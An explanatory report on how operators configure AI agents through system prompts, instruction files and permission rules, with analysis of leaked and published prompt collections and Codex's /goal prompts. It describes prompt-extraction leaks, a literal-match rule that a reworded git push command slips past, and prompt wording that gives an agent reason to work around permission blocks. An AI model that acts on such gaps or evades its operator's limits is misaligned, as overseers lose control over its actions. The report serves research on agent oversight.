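# System Prompts and Tool Permissions in Deployed AI Systems

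## What operators set: instructions, tools and permissions

System prompts and tool permissions are the settings that turn a general-purpose language model into a particular product. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The same model can answer billing questions for a phone company or repair software overnight, and much of the difference comes from how the operator set it up. The operator is the company or person who sets up a model for a product or task and writes its standing instructions. These instructions are called the system prompt, and the model receives them before any message from the user.

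Many operators also give the model tools that let it do things like read a file, run a command or send a message. A model that can act through tools is called an agent. Its operator must also decide how much it may do without a person's approval. The scaffold, which some companies call a harness, is the software that supplies the model's prompt, runs its tools and controls when it stops.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic publicly documents how it works in detail. Other agents differ in some ways but follow much the same basic cycle.

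### One request to a coding agent

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for companies that build their own agents on the software behind Claude Code, gives the example of a developer who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains login code.

The developer's sentence is a small part of what reaches the model. The scaffold places the system prompt ahead of it, which in Claude Code covers how to use tools, behave safely and format answers. The scaffold also sends tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and what inputs it accepts. Next, it sends the instruction file, a text file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that explains how a coding agent should work there. The file might name the command that runs the tests, or list folders to leave alone. According to Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code's scaffold delivers this file as a message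 in the conversation after the system prompt, not as part of it. Someone who obtained only the system prompt would therefore be missing some of the standing instructions.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts from similar components. InfoQ (2026), summarising OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists a system message with general rules, a set of tools, and an input that includes AGENTS.md and information about the local environment.

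Some tools come from outside the product. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. If the developer connects one for the company's database and another for its chat system, the agent can do things that have little to do with auth.ts, such as looking up customer records and posting messages.

The model's first response is a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, in this case to run `npm test`, the command that starts the project's tests. The model only writes the request, and the scaffold decides whether to carry it out.

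In Claude Code's Manual mode, the scaffold shows the developer a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. The prompt displays the command and offers answers including yes, no, and yes without asking again for commands of this kind. If the developer agrees, the scaffold runs the tests and sends the model the output, which shows three failures. The model then issues a tool call to read auth.ts and its test file. Reading inside the project needs no approval, so the scaffold returns the contents immediately. The model next issues calls to edit auth.ts, which brings up another prompt, and to run the tests again. This time all three pass. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message with no tool call.

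If the developer had refused the first command and typed a reason, the model would have received that reason instead of the test results. According to Anthropic, the model typically responds to a denial by trying a different approach or reporting that it could not proceed. A refusal therefore does not necessarily end the task, and the next step depends on the model.

Claude Code saves a "don't ask again" answer as a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that project. After some months, a developer's permissions may consist largely of these saved answers, which nobody designed as a policy.

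### Instructions and rules

Suppose a company does not want the agent to send code to its shared repository, which programmers do with the command `git push`. It could write "never push" in the instruction file. The model would probably comply, but no software would stop it if it did not. The company could instead write a permission rule, a software-enforced setting that allows an action, blocks it or requires approval for it. Anthropic explains in its documentation that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

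In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, an independent guide checked against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, Soldani (2026) describes confusing instructions with permissions as the most common cause of loss of control over agents, but gives no count of cases. The distinction is still sound, and it matters to anyone who reads a leaked prompt. A line that forbids an action is evidence of what the operator wanted, but the prompt may not show whether the agent could have taken the action anyway.

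Claude Code checks permission rules in a fixed order: deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If an operator denies every command that begins with `aws`, the tool for controlling Amazon's cloud services, but allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`. Similarly, if an ask rule matches, Claude Code shows a prompt even when a more specific allow rule also matches.

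A company that builds its own agent on this machinery gets a longer sequence. Anthropic sets out six steps for each tool call:

1. Hooks, which are the operator's own scripts, can block the call or pass it on.
2. A matching deny rule blocks it.
3. A matching ask rule sends it for confirmation.
4. The general permission mode may approve it.
5. A matching allow rule approves it.
6. Whatever remains goes to a function in the operator's program, which can put the question to a person or decide by itself.

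A deny rule still applies when a hook approves the call or when the mode that skips prompts is on. The exception is a type of add-on called a mod, which can approve a call that a deny rule would block if the machine has neither company-managed settings nor a business login.

Permission rules are enforced, but they match the literal text of a command. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` doesn't block `git -C . push`, which has the same effect, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. The instruction "never push" covers both commands but isn't enforced, so an operator who wants to prevent pushes has reason to use both the rule and the instruction.

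The two also interact, because some rules change what is in the model's context. If an operator denies a whole tool by name, Claude Code removes the tool from the context, and the model has no sign that it exists. If the operator denies only certain uses, the model keeps the tool and is refused when it tries one of them. Two companies with the same policy against deleting files could therefore leave a model either unable to attempt a deletion with the missing tool or having to decide what to do after an attempt is refused.

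A limit the user types into the conversation remains an instruction, however firmly worded. Claude Code does not store it as a rule, and it can disappear when the scaffold summarizes a long conversation.

### From asking every time to no checks

In addition to individual rules, an operator or user picks a general mode. Anthropic describes several modes for Claude Code, and they cover most of the range found in agents generally.

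| Mode | What happens when the model requests an action |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | A person approves most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Reading inside the project needs no approval. |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands inside the project run at once, including deletions. Other commands still bring up a prompt. |
| Don't ask | Pre-approved actions run, along with harmless ones such as reading. The software refuses anything that would otherwise need a person's answer. |
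| Auto mode | A second model, not the user, checks each risky action. |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs at once. Deny rules still block, ask rules still bring up a prompt, and a short list of dangerous actions keeps its own checks. |

Several of these auto-approve at least some actions, so the agent takes them without asking a person first. "Don't ask" is quite restrictive, despite its permissive name. It suits unattended jobs in which the operator has listed in advance what the agent may do.

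Unlike all five, which decide whether a call runs, a sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs the call can reach once it is running. An operator can combine a sandbox with a permission mode and choose how much the sandbox covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, but file-editing tools and MCP servers still run directly on the developer's machine. Putting the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine confines those as well. Even then, as Anthropic points out, an agent with a network connection can leak whatever it can read, and an agent that can write to the project can damage the project.

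When the built-in sandbox is on, shell commands confined to it run by default without asking for approval. This makes any figure for how often people let agents act alone harder to interpret, because the permission mode alone does not show what an agent can reach. An agent that never asks but works in a sealed container with a copy of the code may be much safer than one that sometimes asks but works on a laptop holding the passwords to a live database.

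Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a practical reason to move away from asking for permission every time, which is that people who face a stream of prompts stop paying close attention to them. It also describes drawbacks of two alternatives. Sandboxes need new configuration for each new capability, and skipping every check takes no effort but offers no protection. Descriptions of typical permissions need a date because defaults change. The article describes asking as Claude Code's default, but sessions that a developer starts in a terminal now begin in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise.

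A description of a coding agent's setup also needs to specify whose settings it covers, because the operator's job is often split among people who never see one another's part of it. Anthropic writes Claude Code's default system prompt, but a developer can add to it or replace it. A company's administrators can impose permission rules that its developers cannot override. A project team can store instruction files and rules alongside the code, and each developer can add personal settings on top.

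### Settings that a tester writes

Much of the worrying behaviour that researchers have reported in language models comes from contrived evaluations, which are tests whose instructions, tools and events were written to bring out a particular behaviour. A tester could take the auth.ts task, add a line to the system prompt saying that the tests must pass no matter what, supply a tool that switches off the tests, and plant a message from a manager who threatens to cancel the project. The tester may also have written the failing test output, which in ordinary use comes from actually running broken code.

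Synthetic tests are useful because a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions is nearly impossible to study by waiting for it. They also let developers check whether an agent will delete a database without risking a live one. To test the second model behind auto mode, Anthropic used 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company. The set of 52 is small because each case required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to capture and label it. Synthetic cases are easier to produce in large numbers, but they reflect their makers' choices. Even the real sessions came from the staff of one AI company, who may use agents differently from staff at an insurer or a hospital.

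A contrived evaluation can show that a model will do something in the circumstances the tester built. How often such circumstances occur depends on the deployment distribution, which is the mix of instructions, tools, tasks and permissions that a model is given in real use, weighted by frequency. What settings do real deployments have, and what do those settings imply about bad behaviour that people have seen only in tests?

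### Why nobody outside can draw a sample

There is no list of system prompts from which to draw a random sample, as a pollster might draw voters from an electoral roll, so the first question can't be answered by reading the settings of a few thousand deployments chosen at random. Operators keep most system prompts in private code, partly because a good prompt has commercial value, and the conversations that follow contain users' personal and business affairs.

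The records exist but are scattered. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code saves each session as a text file on the user's machine. Claude Code also sends the prompts and the files that the model reads to the company that runs the model. Users and operators can therefore examine their own sessions, but an outside researcher starts with none of these records. A provider, meaning a company that runs models for others, could in principle sample the requests it receives, within its privacy commitments, but it cannot see its competitors' traffic. The text of a request also may not show which permission rules or sandbox applied to the agent, because those belong to the scaffold.

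Outsiders have several kinds of indirect evidence. Leaked prompts, and prompts that companies publish themselves, give the wording behind some well-known products. Public code contains system prompts and instruction files, but only from projects developed in the open. Catalogues of MCP servers list the tools that developers offer to agents, not necessarily the ones agents use. Usage records and surveys give some indication of how much the people they cover let agents do unsupervised. Incident reports sometimes include the instructions or permissions in force when an agent did damage. Experiments that change one setting at a time help to identify which settings affect behaviour and are therefore worth counting. Researchers with access to real conversations can replay them with a new model, which preserves the original prompts and may give the model fewer cues for evaluation awareness, its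 recognition, stated or not, that it is probably in a test.

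## Leaked and officially published system prompts

System prompts become public in three main ways. Users sometimes get a chatbot or agent to reveal its instructions and then post them online. Some companies publish the prompts for their own products. Other prompts are part of code that anyone can read.

Most leaks end up in community collections on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These collections are popular. One listed in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) had about 65,900 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, in July 2025.

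More system prompts have leaked than vendors have published. Anthropic posts the prompts for its Claude chat apps, in an archive that goes back to July 2024. In April 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to do this for its chat products, although xAI also keeps a public repository of prompts for its chatbot, Grok. Published prompts can be incomplete. Willison noticed that xAI blamed a 2025 scandal over Grok on prompt lines that were missing from its repository. Developers who write their own system prompts may not see all the text a model receives either. When Willison gave OpenAI's GPT-5 his own system prompt through the developer interface, the model still knew the current date, which suggests that OpenAI had inserted text before his.

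Open-source code gives the most reliable wording of system prompts. OpenAI released Codex CLI, the terminal version of its coding agent, under an open-source licence in April 2025 (Willison, 2025, *openai/codex*). Google's agent, Gemini CLI, is also open source. Claude Code is closed source, but the package Anthropic distributes includes the prompt. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) analyses the prompts of all three agents.

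Leaked text needs more checking, because a model may paraphrase its instructions, omit parts or make some up. The usual check is to repeat the extraction and compare the results. Willison accepted a leaked prompt for ChatGPT's study mode after several attempts returned the same text. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, asked developers to confirm leaks where they could reach them. Otherwise, they required consistent content in at least seven of ten attempts and the agreement of two researchers. Repetition should catch most invented text, which tends to vary, but finding a passage that the model omits every time requires an official version for comparison.

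### What 407 prompts contain

The most detailed count of what these texts contain is in *Configuration, Not Conscience* by Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026). They merged four community collections in June and July 2026, which gave them 407 prompts from 62 vendors, about 370 of them distinct. One researcher sorted the files by hand into six types.

| Type | Files | Mean words | Standard deviation |
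| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat assistant | 155 | 5,630 | 7,114 |
| Coding agent | 108 | 3,878 | 4,975 |
| Narrow or embedded assistant | 99 | 1,368 | 2,218 |
| Autonomous agent | 22 | 4,590 | 6,906 |
| App builder | 18 | 7,153 | 12,219 |
| Search or research assistant | 5 | 989 | 345 |

The standard deviation of prompt length is larger than the mean for every type except search assistants. A few very long prompts therefore raise the averages, and a typical prompt is probably much shorter than the mean for its type. Patsakis and colleagues describe chat prompts as the longest group, but app builder prompts are longer by their averages. With only 18 app builders and such wide variation, the order of those two groups doesn't mean much.

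A simple program sorted paragraph-sized blocks of the prompts into eight categories, putting each block in the category that best matched its vocabulary. By this count, 58.0% of the words concern tools and protocols, 12.4% formatting and style, 7.4% memory and context, 5.4% safety policy, 2.9% identity and 2.1% legal matters. Warnings about instructions hidden in outside text make up 0.2%, and the remaining 11.7% fell into a catch-all category. In prompts for coding agents and autonomous agents, tools account for more than 80% of the words.

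The program makes a lot of mistakes. In a check of 48 blocks, six from each category, it classified 35 correctly, a precision of 73%. It was right on four of the six tool blocks and four of the six safety blocks. The check relied on automated keyword scoring, with no independent human readers, and six blocks are too few to give a dependable error rate for any category. Still, the gap between tools and safety is wide enough that tools would lead by about 39% to 25% even if a third of the words in the tool category were really safety text.

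For understanding agents, the count's definition of "safety" is a bigger problem than its error rate. Each block goes into only one category, so a paragraph that explains how to run shell commands and ends by requiring approval before deleting files would probably count as tool text, even though the approval requirement is the safety rule for an agent. The 5.4% measures language about harmful content more than operators' efforts to prevent damage. Word counts also don't measure emphasis, and Patsakis and colleagues point out that one sentence can determine a policy.

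They did look at emphasis separately, by collecting 4,725 lines that contain words such as CRITICAL, NEVER or REQUIRED. Of these, 639 concern tool use, 478 file editing and code safety, 468 formatting, and 121 copyright. Only 56 concern harmful content, so emphatic rules about tools outnumber them by about 11 to 1. This ratio is rough, because a line can count in more than one category and the nine categories they list cover at most about half of the lines. It is still what one would expect if prompt writers use capital letters for problems that keep occurring in practice, since malformed tool calls are far more common than requests for weapons.

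Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a leaked prompt resembles a configuration file more than a statement of values, which seems right for agents. In hand-labelled data, the prompts for every coding agent, autonomous agent, app builder and search assistant are mainly operational, while 152 of the 155 chat prompts emphasise caution or truth-seeking. People who read leaked chat prompts to learn what a company believes are therefore reading the only type in which such language is common.

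The 407 files also reflect fewer than 407 separate decisions, because some prompts share text. RooCode, a coding agent that began as a copy of the open-source agent Cline, shares 54% of its five-word sequences with Cline's prompt, and a prompt from the Chinese company Tencent shares 50%. The prompts of the coding agents Devin and Amp, however, have almost no wording in common, even though they are very close in meaning by a standard statistical measure. A line that appears in many coding agents' prompts may therefore have been copied in some cases and written independently for a common task in others.

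### The published and leaked prompts for Claude

Leaked prompts can be compared directly with the official versions in Anthropic's archive. Patsakis and colleagues had both a published and a leaked prompt for five Claude models. They measured what share of the five-word sequences in the published text appeared verbatim in the leak.

| Claude model | Published words | Leaked words | Published sequences found in the leak |
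| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

The published prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Safety policy takes up 34.5% of the published text and 8.9% of the leaked text, while tools take up 17.1% of the published text and 57.2% of the leaked text.

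Safety text makes up a smaller share of the leaked prompts because they are longer, even though they contain more of it. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,100 words of safety text in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. The extra length is mostly instructions for tools. This may well reflect a difference in scope rather than an effort to publish the safety rules and hide the rest. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for conversation, while a leak can also include the tool definitions that the scaffold sends with them.

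The comparison is good evidence that the extracted prompts are real text. A model inventing its instructions would not reproduce three-quarters or more of a document's five-word sequences. The measure is also strict, because one changed word breaks up to five sequences. Changing every twentieth word would stop a quarter of the sequences from matching. Sonnet 4.6 is an exception that small edits would not easily explain. Its leaked prompt might come from a different date or product, but Patsakis and colleagues flag the exception without settling the cause.

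The roughly 17,000 extra words in each leak, which describe what the model can do, have no official counterpart. Accurate copying of the published part makes the rest more likely to be accurate, but it doesn't verify any particular tool or rule. All five pairs come from one vendor, and the four collections contain no comparable archive for any other vendor.

### Autonomy, contradictions and version histories

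Patsakis and colleagues gave each prompt an autonomy score based on mentions of capabilities such as shell access, file editing, browser control, deployment, memory and planning loops, and subtracted one point for language about approval. Anthropic's chat prompts hold 18 of the top 25 places. The rest include prompts for Devin, Manus and Replit, whose makers sell them as agents that carry out whole tasks.

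This ranking is a poor guide to how often an agent can act without asking, because the score mostly reflects how many kinds of tool a prompt describes. Long prompts have room to mention more tools, and the leaked Claude prompts are very long. A prompt that requires approval for every action also loses only one point, the same as a prompt that requires it for one action.

They also searched for conflicting instructions and found 286 files with language that calls for both brevity and thoroughness, and 116 that ban lists in one place and require lists or tables in another. Another search result was that 85 files have language both for and against asking clarifying questions, and 15 contain a safety policy along with language about unrestricted content. The search shows only that both kinds of language occur in the same file. A prompt could sensibly ask for short answers to simple questions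 and long answers to hard ones.

Mason divided Claude Code's prompt of early 2026 into 56 blocks and labelled 21 overlaps and conflicts by hand. Four are direct contradictions about TodoWrite, the tool the agent uses to keep a task list. The general instructions require the agent to always use it, but the instructions for saving code with git forbid it. Mason rates these contradictions as critical because the model must break one instruction or the other. A human reader would probably take the ban as an exception to the general rule, and misusing a to-do list does little harm. Mason was the only labeller and did not test how the model responded to the prompt.

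Mason also describes a more important tension, between persisting and asking. The prompts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all tell the model to persist until the task is fully handled, but also to ask before acting when a task is ambiguous. An agent needs both instructions, because it would be useless if it asked about everything and dangerous if it never asked. But the model has to choose which one applies, and readers cannot predict its choice from the prompt.

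Leaks are a particularly bad guide to how prompts change. Anthropic's archive has 12 dated prompts for its Sonnet models, with an average of 1,319 words added or removed between consecutive prompts. The average is 1,424 for its Opus models, but 15,049 in a series of leaked Claude prompts from a similar period. The largest difference in that series is between the leaks for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, where the later text has 16,946 new words and lacks 9,959 of the old ones. The average change is 9,632 words in the leaked ChatGPT series and 1,940 in the leaked Grok series.

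Some of this could be real, because the leaks include tool instructions that the official archive omits, and tools may change faster than conversational rules. But two people will also capture different prompt texts if their accounts have different features switched on. Patsakis and colleagues treat the leaked series as evidence about the leaks, not the products, which seems the safer reading.

Mason compared two versions of Claude Code. Between them, Anthropic moved many tool definitions out of the prompt into a separate part of the request, and tool definitions fell from 35% to 13% of the prompt. Someone who saw only the two prompts might wrongly think that the agent had lost tools. Within a version, across 49 sessions that Mason recorded in March 2026, only the section with details such as the date and working folder varied. One good copy of the prompt was therefore enough to describe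 a version's default text for that product at that time.

### Custom GPTs and other small applications

Well-known chatbots and coding agents account for very few of the system prompts in existence. OpenAI lets anyone make a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT for a particular purpose. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) puts the number of custom GPTs at three million. A builder writes instructions, or describes the idea in conversation and lets OpenAI's software draft them. The builder can also upload reference files and switch on web search, image generation and code execution. Through what OpenAI calls actions, the GPT can connect to outside services, for example to look up a company's data or file a ticket in its issue tracker.

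Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts in July 2025, 1,107 of them from custom GPTs, such as one that teaches German to beginners and another that designs logos for health apps. The custom GPT prompts average 2,841 characters, or a little under 500 words. The nine published Anthropic prompts in the collection average 11,714 characters.

To find common themes, Neumann and colleagues first read 41 prompts line by line, choosing ones from official sources or ones that they could check against open code. They then used software built on a language model to group the content of the whole collection. They arrived at seven themes:

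- the AI's role and identity
- its capabilities and field of expertise
- its style of communication
- safety, security and legal compliance
- deployment and operation, including tools
- general values and principles
- the quality of its answers

All seven occur in both single-purpose and general-purpose prompts, mostly in similar proportions. Role accounts for a larger share of segments in single-purpose prompts (over 40%) than in general-purpose ones (over 25%). Details of deployment and tools appear in over 40% of general-purpose prompts and over 20% of single-purpose ones.

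The two studies counted different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict a corpus in which 58% of the words concern tools. Neumann and colleagues recorded which themes appear, and they filtered out configuration data before the analysis. Most of their prompts also belong to small applications with little to configure. Where the studies agree, the evidence is weaker than it looks because both used prompts from three of the same community collections.

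Small applications often leak their system prompts. Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and platforms run by ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 revealed their prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions against doing so. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of the top 10,000 custom GPTs that found nearly 90% of prompts exposed.

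Every leaked prompt that Yang and colleagues examined contained the application's task and operating rules. Only 5.1% revealed workflow details, such as which tools to call and with what inputs, and 1.6% contained passwords or similar secrets. The low figure for workflows is consistent with the view that small applications are mostly a role and some rules, although an application's tools need not appear in its prompt. Because leak rates are high, secrecy hides the prompts of few public applications, and a researcher could sample them fairly systematically. The community collections are not sampled this way, and the method cannot reach agents that a company runs only for its own staff.

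### The prompt of a coding agent

Codex CLI's system prompt is a good one to examine because OpenAI publishes it. OpenAI's *gpt-5.1-codex-max_prompt.md* (2025), the prompt for one model in November 2025, is about 12 kilobytes long. Much of it is mundane. It covers which search command is fastest and how to format the closing message, and it discourages purple colour schemes in web design.

In April 2026 OpenAI added a /goal command, which keeps the agent working on an objective the user types in. Willison (2026) explains in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that Codex then loops until it judges the goal complete or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text. Two further prompts drive this loop, and *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the source code, reproduces much of their text. The table lists the lines about how independently the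 agent acts, first from the November 2025 prompt and then from the /goal prompts.

| What the line does | Wording or content | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits scope | "NEVER revert existing changes you did not make unless explicitly requested" | Always |
| Limits scope | On noticing unexpected changes, "STOP IMMEDIATELY" and ask the user | Always |
| Requires approval | No destructive commands unless the user requests or approves them | Always |
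| Requires approval | Request approval before a potentially destructive action that the user did not ask for | Approval setting "on-request", with the sandbox on |
| Urges persistence | "you must always persist and work around constraints to solve the task" | Approval setting "never" |
| Sets a goal | "Continue working toward the active thread goal" | /goal, when a turn ends with the goal still active |
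| Urges persistence | Report being blocked only after the same obstacle in three consecutive goal turns | /goal |
| Ends the work | Start nothing substantial, and summarize progress and remaining work | /goal, when the budget runs out |

The line for the "never" setting could have come from a contrived evaluation. Under this setting, the agent may not ask for approval to run a command, so some encouragement to carry on makes sense. But the prompt doesn't define "constraints", which might mean a missing software package or might include the sandbox. If the user has also turned off the sandbox, the next lines encourage the model to take advantage of that to deliver the best outcome.

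The limits on scope and destructive commands still apply in this setting, but the prompt does not rank them against the instruction to persist. If an agent working overnight under "never" notices changes in the code that it didn't make, one line requires it to stop and ask the user, while another requires it to do its utmost to finish before handing back control. A cautious model would stop and leave a message, but the prompt also supports continuing.

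The table also mixes enforced limits with instructions to the model. Under "on-request", the scaffold runs commands inside the sandbox by default, and the model decides when to ask for permission to go outside it. The sandbox is enforced, but the line about asking before a destructive action is only an instruction. If the sandbox allows such an action, such as deleting a project file, the user can approve it beforehand only if the model asks. Under the stricter "untrusted" setting, the scaffold asks the user to approve most commands.

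In January 2026 OpenAI moved the text about sandboxes and approvals out of this file, which shrank to 7.4 kilobytes. According to the change note in OpenAI's *gpt-5.1-codex-max_prompt.md* (2026), the program assembles a separate message from the user's settings and inserts it at the start of a session and again whenever the settings change. A related Codex prompt from an August 2026 release, archived by the website Tech Dev Notes as *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*, still has the limits on scope and destructive commands but no section on approvals. Anyone who found only that file could wrongly conclude that Codex has no instructions about approval, and could not tell whether the line about working around constraints is still in use.

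The objective a user supplies with /goal is both the starting prompt and the test of completion, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Prompting*. Each time a turn ends with the goal unfinished, the scaffold inserts the continuation text as a hidden user message. Much of this text addresses agents' familiar tendency to stop early and call the job done. It includes the instruction "do not redefine success around a smaller or easier task" and requires the model to treat completion as unproven until it has checked the actual state of the work.

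The rule about obstacles has a similar purpose, since an agent that gives up at the first error is not very useful. However, it makes no exception for deliberate obstacles. If a permission rule blocks an action needed for the goal, the agent is supposed to report that it is stuck only after being blocked in three consecutive turns. Until then, it has reason to look for a way around the block.

Other parts of /goal set limits. The continuation text labels the objective as user-provided data, without the authority of higher-priority instructions. The tool that changes a goal's status lets the model choose only "complete" or "blocked", so only the user or the system can pause or resume a goal. If a turn that the scaffold started on its own produces no meaningful activity, the scaffold doesn't automatically start another.

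Testers who write prompts that press a model to achieve its goal are sometimes told that nobody would write such prompts in practice. The Codex prompts weaken that objection, because OpenAI has shipped this kind of language in a major product. But the Codex prompts also limit the scope of the model's work, so a test that applies the pressure without those limits does not reproduce the conditions in Codex.

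Some lines in a prompt have a narrow purpose. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the Codex prompt for GPT-5.5 forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures while training an earlier model for a "Nerdy" personality, and that the habit spread to later models. Employees noticed it while testing GPT-5.5, so they added the line to the prompt. Someone reading only the prompt would have had little chance of guessing this reason.

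### Limits of the collections

Of the 407 files that Patsakis and colleagues studied, 376 are leaked or reconstructed, and the other 31 come from Anthropic's archive. For 341 files, no second collection has a matching copy, so readers cannot use agreement between collectors as even a weak check. Any of these files might be partial, out of date or altered, and a reader usually cannot tell.

The collections also favour famous products. OpenAI accounts for 113 of the 407 files and Anthropic for 97, together just over half. The collectors are enthusiasts who look for products they can use and other people will want to read about. A bank's internal agent for checking loan documents meets neither condition. Neumann and colleagues did include two prompts from code used at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, but only because someone had published that code.

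Both collections count each prompt once, however much it is used, so neither shows how much traffic the prompts get. About 85% of the prompts in the collection of Neumann and colleagues belong to custom GPTs, while chat assistants and coding agents make up nearly two-thirds of the files in the other study, so a "typical" prompt is quite different in the two. Vendors rarely reveal how much traffic a prompt gets, but OpenAI did so for the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses before the company retired it in March 2026. Although that share represents an enormous number of conversations, a collection would give the prompt the same weight as a custom GPT with ten users.

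Finally, a tool that appears in a prompt may not be available to the agent. The vendor may have switched it off, or may offer it only on some accounts. Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from parts, depending on which features are on. Mason analysed the prompt with every feature switched on, so it may describe tools and modes that few users have ever had together.

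## Prompts and instruction files in public code

Leaked prompts come mostly from famous products. Public code on GitHub covers much less famous deployments, from student projects to tools built at large companies. Some programs contain the prompts they send to a model whenever they run, and many software projects include instruction files for coding agents. In both cases the wording comes directly from the operator's files.

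### Prompts inside ordinary programs

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 different prompts from Python code on GitHub for *Prompts in the Wild*. They searched for two common ways of sending a prompt to a model: a standard chat interface, which supplied 36,916 of the prompts, and templates from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, which supplied the rest. Programmers often store a prompt's wording in one part of a program and use it in another, so the researchers' software traced each prompt back through the code to recover the text. They dropped the prompts it could not recover, along with duplicates and fragments with no real content.

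They call these prompts transactional because a program uses them repeatedly for the same job. For instance, a program might use a model to summarize every complaint a company receives. The developer writes the request once, and the program inserts each new complaint. Most prompts in the collection work this way. Of the prompts that include material for the model to work from, 94% receive it from the program at run time.

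Question answering, general text generation, information extraction and summarization together cover more than 48% of the data. Education is the most common subject area, followed by software development and business.

The average prompt has about seven instruction blocks, and 18% of all blocks concern the main task. Most of the others assign a role, describe the input or specify the output. A third of the blocks are constraints, a broad category that includes requirements about style and format. About 27% of prompts have no constraints, nearly 14% have five or more, and the maximum is 155.

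About 31% of prompts include an instruction not to do something. Most of the examples that Basmov and colleagues give concern the output, such as "don't make the answers too long" and a rule against translating Indonesian text. This makes sense for programs that only need text back, such as one that summarizes complaints, because the model can write too much but can't take actions like deleting a database.

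Basmov and colleagues excluded prompts written for agents that call tools in a loop, although a few may remain. Their collection is good evidence about ordinary software that uses a language model, but it can't show what share of deployments are agents or how often deployments give models the power to act.

In the collection, 64% of the prompts for the chat interface have two messages, nearly always a system message followed by a user message. Another 27% have only one message, and in 70% of those it is a user message. Nearly a fifth of the chat prompts therefore have no system message, and any standing instructions they contain are in the message normally reserved for the user. LangChain templates don't record which kind of message they will become. A search of public code for only system messages would miss both these prompts and the templates.

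A language model labelled the prompts, and one expert checked 100 of them by hand. The labels were right about 90% of the time for subject area and kind of instruction, but only 60% of the time for type of output. The broad proportions are probably sound, but the finer breakdowns need more caution.

Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, used a smaller, more selective sample. They started with 14,834 English records from PromptSet, a GitHub collection from January 2024, and kept only projects with at least five stars and an update in the past year. After removing duplicates and very short prompts, they had 2,163 templates, which are prompts with blanks for the program to fill in. The projects include tools from Uber and Microsoft.

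The most common components in these templates are the task, context, output format or style, and constraints, which broadly matches the larger collection. Since the star requirement removes many personal demos, this match is some evidence that toy projects aren't responsible for the pattern. The evidence isn't strong, because both groups came from public code and were labeled by a language model. In a hand-checked sample, Mao and colleagues found that 86% of the component labels were correct, but only 66% of prompts had every label correct.

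### What developers tell coding agents

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 instruction files written for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. The files come from 1,925 repositories, each with at least five stars and some work by coding agents. The median length is 485 words for Claude Code, 336 for Codex and 535 for Copilot, while the coding agent prompts in the leaked collections average nearly 3,900 words. A project's own instructions are therefore usually a small addition to a long text from the vendor.

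Two people read a random sample of 332 files and recorded which of 16 subjects each file covered. Tests were the most common subject, appearing in 75.9% of files, followed by how to write the code (70.8%) and the structure of the software (68.1%). About 24% described the agent's role or how it should behave, and 14.8% covered security.

Two studies of rule files for Cursor, a code editor built around AI assistance, also found little about security in them. In *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) gathered 12,110 files in the older .cursorrules format. They closely read 65 rule files, including 14 in a newer format, and labelled the instructions in them. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) used a language model to label each line of the newer-format rules in 401 generally more popular repositories.

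The results look inconsistent until one notices what each percentage counts.

| Study | What the percentage counts | Share concerning security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Files, in a sample of 332 | 14.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | Labelled instructions, in a sample of 65 files | About 4.4% |
| Jiang and Nam | Repositories, out of 401 | 34% |
| Jiang and Nam | Lines of rules in those repositories | 2% |

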